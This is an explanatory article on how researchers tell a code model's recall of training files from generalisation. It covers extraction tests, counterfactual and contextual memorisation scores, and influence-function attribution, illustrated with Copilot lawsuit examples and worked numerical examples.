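# Telling recall of training code from generalisation: counterfactual memorisation, influence and membership inference

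## What it means to say that a model recalled code

A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Its developers fit the network's parameters to a very large collection of existing text, called its training data. For models that write software, this data includes source code, much of it from public repositories, and their output sometimes matches a file in the data word for word. The model has recalled the code if the match depends on its having trained on that code or a copy of it, and has generalised if it would have produced the same code without training on either. The output is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes indirect evidence.

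In 2022, owners of open-source code sued GitHub and OpenAI over Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and Copilot, the GitHub coding assistant that runs on a version of Codex. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2022) reproduces what Copilot wrote after the opening `function isPrime(n) {`. The resulting eleven-line function rejects numbers below 2, tries every possible divisor smaller than n, and returns true if none divides n evenly. The textbook *Think JavaScript* contains the same eleven lines. In a hypothetical second case, a model produces a thirty-line function with odd numerical constants and a comment complaining about a colleague's date format, and this function matches a training file too.

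Most programmers would suspect that the thirty-line function was copied, because nobody would come up with its constants and grumbling comment independently. They would be less suspicious of the prime test. There are few sensible ways to write a beginner's prime test, and someone who had never opened the book could easily write this one. The plaintiffs nevertheless pleaded it as copying, and pointed out that it wastes time by checking divisors beyond the square root of n. Since they also describe this as a common beginner's error, it doesn't point to any particular source.

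In a more telling example from the complaint, Codex was asked for a function that checks whether a number is even, and it added some test lines, the last of which carried the comment `// → ??`. In the textbook *Eloquent JavaScript*, the question marks are a blank for the reader to fill in. Reasoning about even numbers would not produce them, so the text almost certainly comes from the book. It may have come through a reader's copy rather than the author's, because many readers store their exercises on GitHub. Professional code can also be odd without being rare. The video game Quake 3 contains a routine for inverse square roots that baffled its first outside readers, but many tutorials now explain it step by step, according to Scientific American's *The mathematical mystery inside the legendary ’90s shooter Quake 3*.

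### Generation probability

Putting numbers on these intuitions starts with how a model writes. It works in tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given everything so far, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, the software around it picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. The generation probability of a piece of code is the probability that the model produces exactly that continuation after a given prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write it as a product. For a prompt p and a continuation of n tokens y₁ to yₙ,

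P(y₁ … yₙ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Small differences in per-token probability compound over a long continuation. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, a 50-token continuation has probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so it would appear about once in 200 samples on average. At 0.99 per token, the probability is about 0.6. Length also matters, since a 10-token continuation at 0.9 per token has a probability of about 0.35.

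*How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) explains that one can obtain these numbers without generating any text, by feeding the model the prompt and the true continuation together, reading off the probability it gave to each actual token, and multiplying those probabilities.

A high product does not by itself show recall. After `for (let i = 2; i < n;` any competent model of JavaScript will be nearly certain of `i++`. The informative tokens are those that the context does not determine. A model with no knowledge of an arbitrary eight-digit constant can do little better than one chance in ten per digit, or one in a hundred million for all eight, so programming skill cannot explain near-certainty on every digit.

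### The extraction test

Extraction means prompting a model so that it outputs a piece of its training data, word for word or nearly so. The usual test comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and lets it continue by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If the continuation equals the true suffix, the suffix counts as extractable. The prefix and suffix are usually 50 tokens each, according to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024). In the mostly English data that Carlini and colleagues used, 50 tokens are about 25 words.

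Greedy decoding takes little compute and gives the same output every time, but it reduces a probability to a yes or no. If the correct token is the most likely one at every step of a 50-token passage, with a probability of 0.9 each time, the greedy test always succeeds, although ordinary sampling would produce the passage only about once in 200 tries. The test also rejects near matches. For a passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that one model's greedy continuation failed the test because it differed from the book by a single punctuation mark, even though the exact text was almost as probable (0.143 against 0.148). Many researchers therefore accept near matches, up to some edit distance or above some score for shared word sequences. Satvaty and colleagues report that one such relaxation doubled the measured amount of memorisation.

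Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, distinguish completion, where the model produces the expected suffix, from extraction, which also requires that the passage was in the training data. A text is a member if it was in the training data and a non-member otherwise, but both labels depend on a rule for what counts as the same text. Suppose the training data contain the thirty-line function only with one variable renamed. The original function is a member if the rule tolerates a few edits, but a non-member if the rule requires an exact match. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues make the tolerance explicit and call a text a non-member only if nothing in the training data is within that distance of it.

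Their measurements also show that a short match is weak evidence of memorisation. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages from that data and on comparable passages from after its cutoff date. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later passages, which it cannot have memorised. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

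### Four explanations of a match

Even a long match with a known member leaves four explanations open.

The model may be recalling one file. This is what people usually mean by memorisation, but it is hard to isolate. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sequences that Pythia, a family of open models, reproduces from its training data. It set aside sequences that had at least six duplicates or followed a simple repeating or counting pattern, and called the rest recollection. Recollection made up 4.5% of the reproduced sequences for the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 11.3% for the largest (12 billion). However, much of the code in this category followed templates that the pattern filter was too simple to catch, so these shares probably overstate recall of rare code.

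Recall of something widely repeated is far more common. GitHub (2021) examined 453,780 Python suggestions from an internal trial of Copilot and found 473 that shared a run of at least 60 words and symbols with training code. The investigator removed near-repeats, which left 185, then set aside 144 of these by hand as repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, or code with few natural alternatives. Each of the remaining 41 appeared in at least ten files, and 35 of them in more than a hundred. The count of 41 depends heavily on the investigator's judgement, which was the only means of separating snippets that many people had copied from snippets that many people had written independently.

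A model can also assemble a text from near copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted artificial 100-token sequences in books and trained a model on them. They measured how well a statistical test could tell the planted sequences from fresh ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single copy gave a score of 0.59 and ten exact copies gave 0.90. When nine of the ten copies each had four tokens changed, the score was 0.87, so the altered copies reinforced the original almost as strongly as exact ones did. Liu and colleagues trained models on educational web pages, collected 50-token passages that the models could complete from the first half, deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. For every such passage that the researchers looked up, they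 found near copies remaining in the training data.

The remaining possibility is independent derivation, in which the model works out the text from the prompt and general knowledge of such text. When Liu and colleagues deleted every training passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target, the model could still complete about 1% of the targets, and these tended to be patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Carlini and colleagues had earlier given GPT-2 prompts from a dataset it was not trained on. It completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a similar-sized model that was trained on that dataset. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases. Its own training data may well have contained the stock phrases, so derivation probably doesn't account for all of the 6%.

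The four explanations differ in what would happen if someone deleted the matching file and retrained the model. Recall of one file would stop. Recall of repeated code would continue because other copies would remain, and assembly would continue because near copies would remain. Derivation would be unaffected. This thought experiment is the basis of counterfactual memorisation, which measures how much better a model does on an example when that example was in its training data. It also shows that the division between recall and generalisation is unclear for assembly, which could be either, depending on whether a near copy counts as a copy. A single output may also have more than one explanation. In the thirty-line function, the model could derive the loops and recall the constants.

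### Why code is a hard case

Recall is harder to identify in code than in prose. A programming language has a fixed syntax, and a program with a missing bracket does not run, so many tokens are close to forced. Convention narrows the choice further, since a loop counter is usually named `i` and a function that tests for primes `isPrime`. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025), control-flow statements such as `if` and `for` were the second most common kind of memorised construct, at 25%, but these were mostly loose matches, and a loose match on a `for` loop is very weak evidence of recall.

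Programmers also copy on a large scale. Many files begin with a licence or other boilerplate, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) lists licences prominently among the passages that a small OLMo 2 model completes word for word. Developers fork projects, which means copying a whole repository and developing the copy separately. They also vendor libraries, which means keeping a copy of someone else's code inside their own project. A file may therefore have many identical or slightly edited copies in the training data.

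Software engineers refer to such similar pieces of code as "code clones". *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) lists the four agreed types, illustrated here with the prime test.

| Clone type | What may differ | A clone of the prime test |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Spacing, layout and comments | The same code on fewer lines, with a comment on top |
| Type 2 | Also names and literal values | `n` becomes `candidate` |
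| Type 3 | Also some statements | An added line returns true at once for 2 |
| Type 4 | The syntax as a whole; behaviour stays the same or similar | A recursive version |

Researchers disagree on how similar two pieces of code must be to count as Type 3 or Type 4 clones. An extraction test that requires identical tokens can miss even a Type 1 clone if the spacing differs. Tests that allow a few edits catch some Type 2 and Type 3 clones, but no comparison of text detects Type 4 clones.

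Yet shared behaviour is poor evidence of copying. *Think JavaScript*'s prime test behaves like every other correct prime test because both are correct. For this reason, *On Code Reuse from StackOverflow* (2023), a study of how human programmers reuse code, excludes Type 4 clones. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) includes them, but only counts a case if a similar model that was not exposed to the code fails to reproduce the behaviour. Hard-coded business rules that nobody could guess are therefore much more likely to count than code whose behaviour follows from its name.

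### Who needs the answer

People who build benchmarks need to know whether a model solved a test problem or had already trained on the solution. They usually look for overlap between the test problems and the training data, but their rules for what counts as overlap vary widely. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI checked GPT-4's training data for shared runs of 50 characters, and Meta checked Llama 3's for runs of eight tokens. An eight-token match can be the head of an ordinary `for` loop, and renaming a few variables may be enough to break up a 50-character match.

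In copyright disputes, the identity of the source matters. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, propose that lawyers treat a work as memorised when one can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece of training data. Even an exact match does not meet this definition if it is a coincidence. Privacy auditors have an easier task when they look for passwords or access keys, because a model cannot derive a random string. The chance of guessing a key of 40 random hexadecimal digits is about one in 10⁴⁸, so a single correct output is enough to show that the key leaked from somewhere, but it does not show which file the key came from.

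Evaluators who want to predict how a model will do on new problems care less about the source of a match than about whether the ability behind it carries over. For them, assembling code from near copies can be a useful skill, since much of programming is adapting existing code, but the owner of that code may see the same output as a copy.

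## Counterfactual memorisation: the difference one training example makes

The thought experiment of deleting a file and retraining the model has a precise form, which comes from research on classifiers. A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, for example "bird" to a photograph. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined how strongly a training algorithm memorises the label of one training example:

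mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h ← A(S)] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h ← A(S without i)]

Here A is the training algorithm, S the training set, xᵢ the input of example i, yᵢ its label, and h the classifier that training produces. The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance, such as the network's random starting parameters. Suppose that 95 of 100 classifiers trained with a certain photograph label it correctly, and 93 of 100 trained without it also do. The label's score is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02. If a photograph of a car is mislabelled "bird", 95 of 100 classifiers trained with it might reproduce the wrong label, compared with 1 of 100 trained without it, which gives a score of 0.94. Feldman suggests 0.5 as a possible threshold for calling a label memorised.

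### Why accurate models memorise

Feldman wanted to explain why accurate classifiers fit even odd and mislabelled examples, which is a fault according to standard theory. His explanation starts from the long tail of real data. A class such as "bird" consists of many subgroups (species, angles, backgrounds), a few common and most rare, so a training set will contain many subgroups that appear only once. If nothing else in the data reveals the right label for such a subgroup, the classifier can label it correctly only by storing the label of that one example.

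Whether memorising the label helps depends on how common the subgroup really is. If it makes up about 1/n of all data, more of its members will probably turn up later, and the memorised label will help with them. If the example is an outlier, the label is useless for later data. One example is not enough to tell these cases apart, so an algorithm that does not memorise outliers will also miss useful rare examples.

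Feldman calculates how much error a classifier adds by not fitting rare examples, using a case with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples. The frequency of the i-th most common subgroup is proportional to 1/i, so about 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subgroup. Each of these examples that the classifier fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of training examples. In a ten-class problem where the best possible algorithm has an error of about 15%, an algorithm that doesn't fit these examples does about 7 percentage points worse.

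The same reasoning would apply to a code model when an obscure library appears in only one training file. The model may be able to help the next programmer who uses the library only if it has stored how that file calls it, so a high memorisation score for one file is compatible with useful behaviour on others. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features, which memorised examples can also help a model handle.

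### Estimating the score from random subsets

Computing Feldman's score directly is impractical for any large dataset. Estimating it to within a standard deviation of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 training runs for each omitted example, or about five million runs for 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) avoided this by training each model on a random 70% of the data. Each example is then in the training data of about 70% of the models and absent from the rest, so the same set of models can be used to compare training with and without any example. The number of runs needed depends on the desired precision and doesn't grow with the dataset.

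They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on each of two smaller image datasets. About 32% of the ImageNet training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing these and retraining lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6. The gap is modest, but many of the high-scoring examples were ambiguous or mislabelled, and on the standard view removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones. The result therefore favours Feldman's explanation.

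### The version for language models

A document has no single label to get right. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, therefore replaced the probability of a correct label with a measure M of how well a model predicts a whole text x:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

S is now a random subset of the training corpus, A(S) is the model trained on S, and E is an average over many subsets and training runs. M is per-token accuracy, the share of tokens in a text that match the model's top prediction when it is given the true text up to that point.

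The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw m random subsets of the corpus, all of the same size.
2. Train one model from scratch on each subset.
3. For a given document, sort the models into an IN group, whose subsets contained the document, and an OUT group, whose subsets did not.
4. Measure every model's accuracy on the document, average within each group, and subtract the OUT average from the IN average.

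For the next document, the tester repeats only the last two steps. A model that was IN for one document may be OUT for another. The tester can also use the same models to measure counterfactual influence, which is how much one document changes predictions for a different text.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three English corpora: RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and Wiki40B:en (Wikipedia). Each model was trained on a random quarter of the first 2.1 million or so documents in its corpus, so each document had about 100 IN models and 300 OUT models. The models had about 112 million parameters and were trained for 60 epochs.

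The researchers checked whether 400 models were enough by splitting them into separate groups and comparing how the groups ranked documents. The rankings varied a good deal with only a few models per group, but nearly agreed with 96. A ranking from 192 models had a correlation of at least 0.99 with the ranking from all 400.

### A worked example

The accuracies below are invented. They are for three files in a hypothetical code corpus: one with an unusual function, one with a common licence header, and one with compressed image data pasted in as text.

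| Text | IN average | OUT average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual function | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Licence header | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Compressed image data | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Models trained on the file with the licence header predict the header better than models trained on the function predict the function. But models trained without that file predict the header almost as well, because they learned the same words from thousands of other files. The header hardly counts as memorised, since training on this particular file makes almost no difference to how well models predict it.

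For the function, the OUT models still get 55% of the tokens right, presumably the syntax and the conventional names. Training on the file raises this by 37 percentage points, and the added tokens probably include the odd constants and the wording of the comments. The score thus separates what the model could derive from what it had to recall within a single output, but the average doesn't show which tokens are which. A tester can find out by comparing the two groups of models token by token.

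The image data also has a low score, but because it is so hard to predict that even the IN models fail to learn it. A low score can therefore occur either when every model predicts the text well or when none does, and the IN average distinguishes the two cases.

Averaging over many models matters most for small differences. If accuracy on a given file varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between one IN model and one OUT model has a standard error of about 0.07, which is about seven times the header's 0.01. With 100 IN models and 300 OUT models, the standard error falls to about 0.006.

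### Which texts scored high and low

In RealNews, text that looked unlike ordinary English prose scored highest. A news report in all capitals scored 0.65, and a recipe and a page mixing English with Arabic each scored about 0.58. Reports of specific events scored lower, such as a story about a suspended student in Texas at 0.28. Automatically generated notices about stock options, which repeat the same wording with a different company and price each time, scored about 0.04. In Wikipedia, formulaic articles about small places in Virginia also scored low. Badly formatted text that the models could not learn, like the image data in the example, scored low too. The highest scores went to documents of medium difficulty.

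Most documents had modest scores. The RealNews models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their own training documents and 31.1% in new ones, which implies an average score of roughly 0.16. About 85% of documents never scored above 0.2 during training.

It is unclear how far these results apply to source code. Code has many rare tokens and a rigid layout, which were associated with high scores here, but it is also repetitive, which was associated with low scores. Zhang and colleagues say that programming languages might show new patterns. They also note that their models and datasets were orders of magnitude smaller than those behind systems such as GPT-4. They expect larger models to reveal more interesting cases, including strong effects between texts that share a meaning but no wording.

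### What the score predicts about extraction

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, describe the extraction test as a shortcut to counterfactual memorisation. The tester measures only the IN side and assumes that the OUT side is zero, meaning that no model could complete the passage without having trained on it. Lesci and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for long, complex strings but unreliable for short or simple ones, where the two measures can therefore differ.

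Some code, such as the licence header, should be extractable without being counterfactually memorised. The same is true of the textbook prime test if models can write it without the textbook. In their retraining experiment, Liu and colleagues found many such passages in ordinary web text. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the test on a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, replacing the documents that contained 1,000 memorised sequences with other documents. A significant fraction of the sequences remained extractable.

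These experiments removed every exact copy of a passage, whereas Zhang and colleagues' score measures the effect of removing one document. Code that appears in many files can therefore score near zero even if no model could write it without training on at least one of them.

Conversely, a text can have a high score and still fail the extraction test. An accuracy of 0.92 means about four wrong tokens in every 50, which is enough to fail an exact test. Per-token accuracy is also easier to score well on, because the tester supplies the true text at every step, so one error does not lead to the next. When a model generates freely, a wrong token becomes part of the context, and the text after it may diverge from the original. The RealNews models got fewer than half the tokens right even in their own training documents, so they could hardly have recited most of them, including many with sizeable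 scores.

The clearest evidence of recall is therefore a passage that IN models reproduce in full and OUT models do not. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may well reproduce a rare, high-scoring text word for word if someone finds the right prompt.

A related prediction is that a model should have little need to store what it can work out. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TRAP* with invented files about job applicants. They fine-tuned Pythia models (trained them further on new data) to produce each applicant's portal number, which a hidden rule determined from six details in the file. The rule had five levels, from a small lookup table to a complicated arithmetic scramble. The researchers then removed the file from the prompt, leaving only the applicant's name and application number, and measured how much the model's scores for applicants in its training data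 differed from those for new applicants.

With the easiest rule, the models learned to calculate the numbers within a few epochs and memorised almost nothing, provided that training stopped when performance on held-out data peaked. With the harder rules, they never found the pattern and memorised each applicant's number instead. The files were the same at every level of difficulty, so the difference came from how easy the rule was to learn. This is good evidence that models mainly memorise what they cannot derive, though it comes from small models and artificial data.

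### Contextual memorisation

The OUT side of the comparison changes during training, because a model's predictions for a string it hasn't trained on improve as it learns the general patterns of the language, then often get worse as it overfits its training strings. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* that the fair comparison is with the best prediction a model ever reaches without training on the string. They use the term contextual memorisation for the amount by which a model trained on the string exceeds that level. "Context" includes both the prompt and everything the model can learn from other strings.

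In their analogy, an English speaker and a German speaker both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words from knowing the language, so their perfect recital relies less on memory than the English speaker's.

They measure prediction by loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the true tokens. Contextual memorisation begins when the loss of the model that trains on the string drops below the lowest loss that a model reaches without it. From then on,

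contextual score = (lowest loss without the string − current loss with it) / lowest loss without the string

In their version of counterfactual memorisation, the loss without the string at the same epoch takes the place of the lowest one. These invented losses show the difference:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without the string | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
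| Loss with the string | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Counterfactual memorisation begins at epoch 2, as soon as training on the string gives any advantage. Contextual memorisation begins only at epoch 4, when the loss falls below 0.8. At epochs 2 and 3 the model has only learned earlier what it could still have learned from other strings. By epoch 6 the counterfactual score is 0.75 and the contextual score is 0.63, because part of the apparent advantage comes from the other model getting worse. Ghosh and colleagues prove that contextual memorisation never begins earlier or scores higher than counterfactual memorisation.

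Both measures can contradict tests based only on how well a model reproduces a string. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on strings from an artificial language with a known grammar, and followed three strings that occurred with different frequencies. Under a fixed loss threshold, the most frequent string counted as memorised first, at epoch 6, and the others followed in order of frequency, at epochs 10 and 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures reversed the order. A frequent string in this language uses grammar rules that many other strings share, so a model can predict it well even without training on it, and takes longer to do better than that. Similarly, with a larger training set, more strings fell below the fixed threshold, while contextual and counterfactual memorisation decreased.

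Zhang and colleagues' scores would presumably be lower under the stricter, contextual measure. Their models began to overfit at around epoch 5 but trained for 60 epochs, so the OUT averages come from models that were probably past their best performance on unseen text. The two measures should differ much less for a model that makes a single pass through its data, since its predictions for unseen text usually keep improving until training ends.

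The contextual threshold better matches the question of whether a model could have written some code without the file. It is no easier to compute, because it also requires a model trained without the string, and records from throughout its training. Ghosh and colleagues save effort by substituting an unseen string of the same frequency. This works in a language where frequency largely determines difficulty, but they acknowledge that it may fail elsewhere. It would often fail in code, where a routine date formatter and a function full of arbitrary constants may each occur once, yet the formatter is far easier to predict.

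### An average over runs and a single model

A developer who finds their function in Copilot's output wants to know what one particular model did, but the scores of Feldman and of Zhang and colleagues are averages over many models. Lesci and colleagues call what these averages measure architectural memorisation, because it describes what a type of model tends to do when trained in a certain way. For a single model, the relevant quantity is the difference between its actual performance on the file and the performance it would have had if the same training run had skipped the file. The second performance can't be observed, because the run without the file never took place.

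Suppose that half of the IN models reproduce a function in full and none of the OUT models do. The score for full reproduction is 0.5, which is an average over models that each either reproduce the whole function or don't. If the developer's model reproduces it, we can still firmly conclude that the model needed the file in its training data, because none of the OUT models reproduced the function without it. If 30% of the OUT models had also reproduced it, we could not tell whether the developer's model would have done so without the file. The difference between the average and a single model therefore matters most for moderately predictable code.

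An average over runs also hides the effect of when a model trained on a file. Lesci and colleagues studied this in the Pythia models, whose developers published copies of the parameters saved at regular points in training. They measured the change in a model's log-probability for a batch of training text, from just before the model trained on it to some later point, and subtracted the change for held-out text over the same period. If the log-probability rose by 30 for the batch and by 10 for the held-out text, they would attribute 20 to training on the batch. This assumes that both would have risen by the same amount if the model had not trained on the batch. At the end of the first pass through the data, the models had memorised the most recent batches best, and larger models retained more.

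This method needs no retraining and describes an actual model, but it gives only an average over a batch, which for Pythia holds 1,024 sequences, so it can't isolate the effect of one file. The subset method can estimate that effect, but only as an average over models.

Each OUT model that Zhang and colleagues trained lacked both the document being tested and about three quarters of the rest of the corpus. A model trained on everything except one file would have had more related code to learn from and would probably predict the file better, so scores from small subsets are likely to overstate the difference that one file makes to the full model. The exact choice of model may matter less. Feldman and Zhang found that image classifiers with different designs but similar accuracy had memorised largely the same examples.

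### The cost of the missing model

All these methods except the one based on saved parameters require new training runs, and the computation adds up quickly even with small models. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) retrained a 124-million-parameter model 50 times, each time removing one of 50 target passages from a Wikipedia corpus. For current large models, researchers often regard training even one comparison model as impractical, according to *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025).

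Retraining only part of a model misses most of the memorisation. Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all the data, then retrained just its last layer on each subset, which was 720 times faster. They found 38 examples with scores above 0.25, whereas full retraining had found 18,099. Most of the memorisation was in the earlier layers, which had trained on every example, so none of these models was OUT. For the same reason, a code model that has trained on a file cannot become an OUT model for that file through further training on other code.

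Another way to reduce computation is to train only two models. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split their data into random halves and trained one model on each, so that every text had one IN model and one OUT model. Training two models takes little compute, but the results include all the run-to-run noise that Zhang and colleagues averaged out over 400 models, so they can reveal only large differences for any one text. *Hubble* (2025) applies the idea at a larger scale, using pairs of models with one or eight billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. In each pair, one model trained on standard data and the other on data into which the researchers had inserted extra texts. A single pair allows a comparison for every inserted text, but not for the ordinary files, which both models trained on.

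Tiwari and colleagues propose a measure that does not need a second model. They divide the probability of a continuation after its own prefix by its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. A high ratio means that the continuation is closely tied to its prefix, which they treat as a sign of memorisation. If the ratio is low, the text is common regardless of the prefix. On their 50 targets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that an extraction test would label as memorised were statistically common by this measure. Even in a set of sequences that each occurred only once in the training data, about 40% were.

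This ratio can filter out text that is common everywhere, but it cannot separate recall from derivation when the prompt describes what the code should do. The body of a prime test is very likely after `function isPrime(n) {` and very unlikely after a random piece of another program, so its ratio is high, even though a competent model could derive the body from the prefix.

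## Influence: tracing an output back to training files

To measure counterfactual memorisation, a researcher picks a training file and tests how well models predict that same file. A developer with a suspicious output starts instead with one piece of generated code and millions of files that could have contributed to it. The relevant measure is then a file's influence on another text, which is how much training on the file changes a model's predictions for that text.

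### Counterfactual influence

Zhang and colleagues define the influence of a training text x on another text x′ as

infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[M(A(S), x′) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x′) | x ∉ S]

The symbols have the same meaning as in the formula for counterfactual memorisation. The tester again sorts the models by whether they trained on x, but now measures their accuracy on x′. Suppose models that trained on a certain date-handling file correctly predict 70% of the tokens in a generated function, and models that didn't train on it predict 58%. The file's influence on the function is then 0.12. If x′ is x, the formula gives the memorisation score.

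The researchers reused their 400 models to estimate the influence of each training document on news articles held back from training. For a typical held-back article, no single document had an influence much above zero. The largest values came from near copies. The same Reuters article at two web addresses scored 0.378, two websites' versions of an agency report about Pope Benedict scored 0.121, and two separate reports of a turkey recall scored 0.036. Below 0.02, the researchers could see no relationship between the texts.

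They also measured influence on 24,576 articles written by Grover, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on RealNews. The highest values were about half as large as those for the held-back articles. This is only weak evidence that Grover seldom recalls its training data, for two reasons. The analysis covered only part of the corpus that Grover trained on, and the scores describe how well 400 much smaller models predict Grover's articles, which may differ from how Grover came to write them.

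### Influence functions

Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating influence from a single finished model. They come from statistics, where they date from the 1970s. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled them up to models with 52 billion parameters. The idea is to imagine giving one training file z slightly more weight, refitting the model, and seeing how the loss on an output q changes. The calculation has four steps:

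1. Compute the gradient of the output's loss, g_q. This is a list with one number per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases.
2. Compute the gradient of the training file's loss, g_z, in the same way. Training on the file pushes the parameters in the opposite direction to this gradient.
3. Multiply g_z by the inverse of the Hessian H, a matrix that describes how the total training loss curves around the current parameters. This accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data resists each change.
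4. Multiply the result by g_q, parameter by parameter, and add up the products.

In symbols,

influence(z, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

A positive score means that more weight on the file would make the output more probable.

A toy model with two parameters shows why the Hessian matters. Let the output's gradient be (2, 1), file A's gradient (3, 0) and file B's gradient (0, 2). Without the Hessian, A scores 2 × 3 = 6 and B scores 1 × 2 = 2. Suppose the training loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, so the rest of the data constrains the first parameter much more than the second. Dividing by the curvature gives A a score of 6/4 = 1.5 and B a score of 2/0.5 = 4, so B is more influential.

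### What large models force researchers to leave out

The formula assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss. Neural networks usually have many equally good solutions, and developers stop training before reaching any of them, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. It is also far too big to invert directly, with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion parameters.

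Grosse and colleagues therefore replace the Hessian with a related matrix, the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian, which always has an inverse. With this matrix, the score instead estimates how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit the file better while keeping its parameters and outputs close to what they were. If a file changed the course of training early on, the score is likely to miss that effect.

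An approximation called EK-FAC makes the new matrix manageable. It treats the network's layers as independent of each other and, within each layer, treats the incoming signals as independent of the gradients at the output. Each layer's matrix then breaks down into two much smaller ones. The calculation also leaves out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and covers only a sample of the training data, so the most influential file may be missing from the ranking.

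Some methods simplify further. Gradient similarity drops the Hessian, so it would pick the wrong file in the toy example. TRAK and TrackStar compress the gradients and estimate the curvature from the compressed versions, which saves memory but loses detail.

Another problem particularly affects memorised text. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard loss gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a model has learned an odd constant so well that p is 0.999, this factor is 0.001. The tokens that best identify the source of an output may therefore add almost nothing to the source's score.

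Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as made-up functions that always return a fixed value, and tested whether influence methods could find the documents that taught each fact. With one document per function, TRAK found about 90% of the documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per function, these shares fell to under 10% and 45%. Using a loss without the factor 1 − p, and scoring each document only by its most influential tokens, raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

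### Checking estimates against retraining

An influence score predicts how the output would change without a file, so the direct check is to remove data and retrain. Grosse and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation, so they compared EK-FAC with a direct calculation of the nudged model. EK-FAC matched that calculation better than gradient similarity did. This supports their approximation of the matrix, but doesn't show whether the scores predict the effect of removing a file.

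In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. They removed random subsets of the training data, retrained the model without each one, and measured the loss on a test example. The linear datamodeling score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of these losses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When they removed 1% of an image classifier's training data, existing methods scored about 0.25. On a fine-tuned Gemma-2B language model, existing methods did no better than chance.

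Their own method, MAGIC, scored 0.96 and 0.97 in the same tests. MAGIC works backwards through every training update to calculate exactly how the final loss responds to the weight of each training example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation can predict the effect of removing any subset of the examples. MAGIC also fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so its predictions are about one specific model rather than an average over many.

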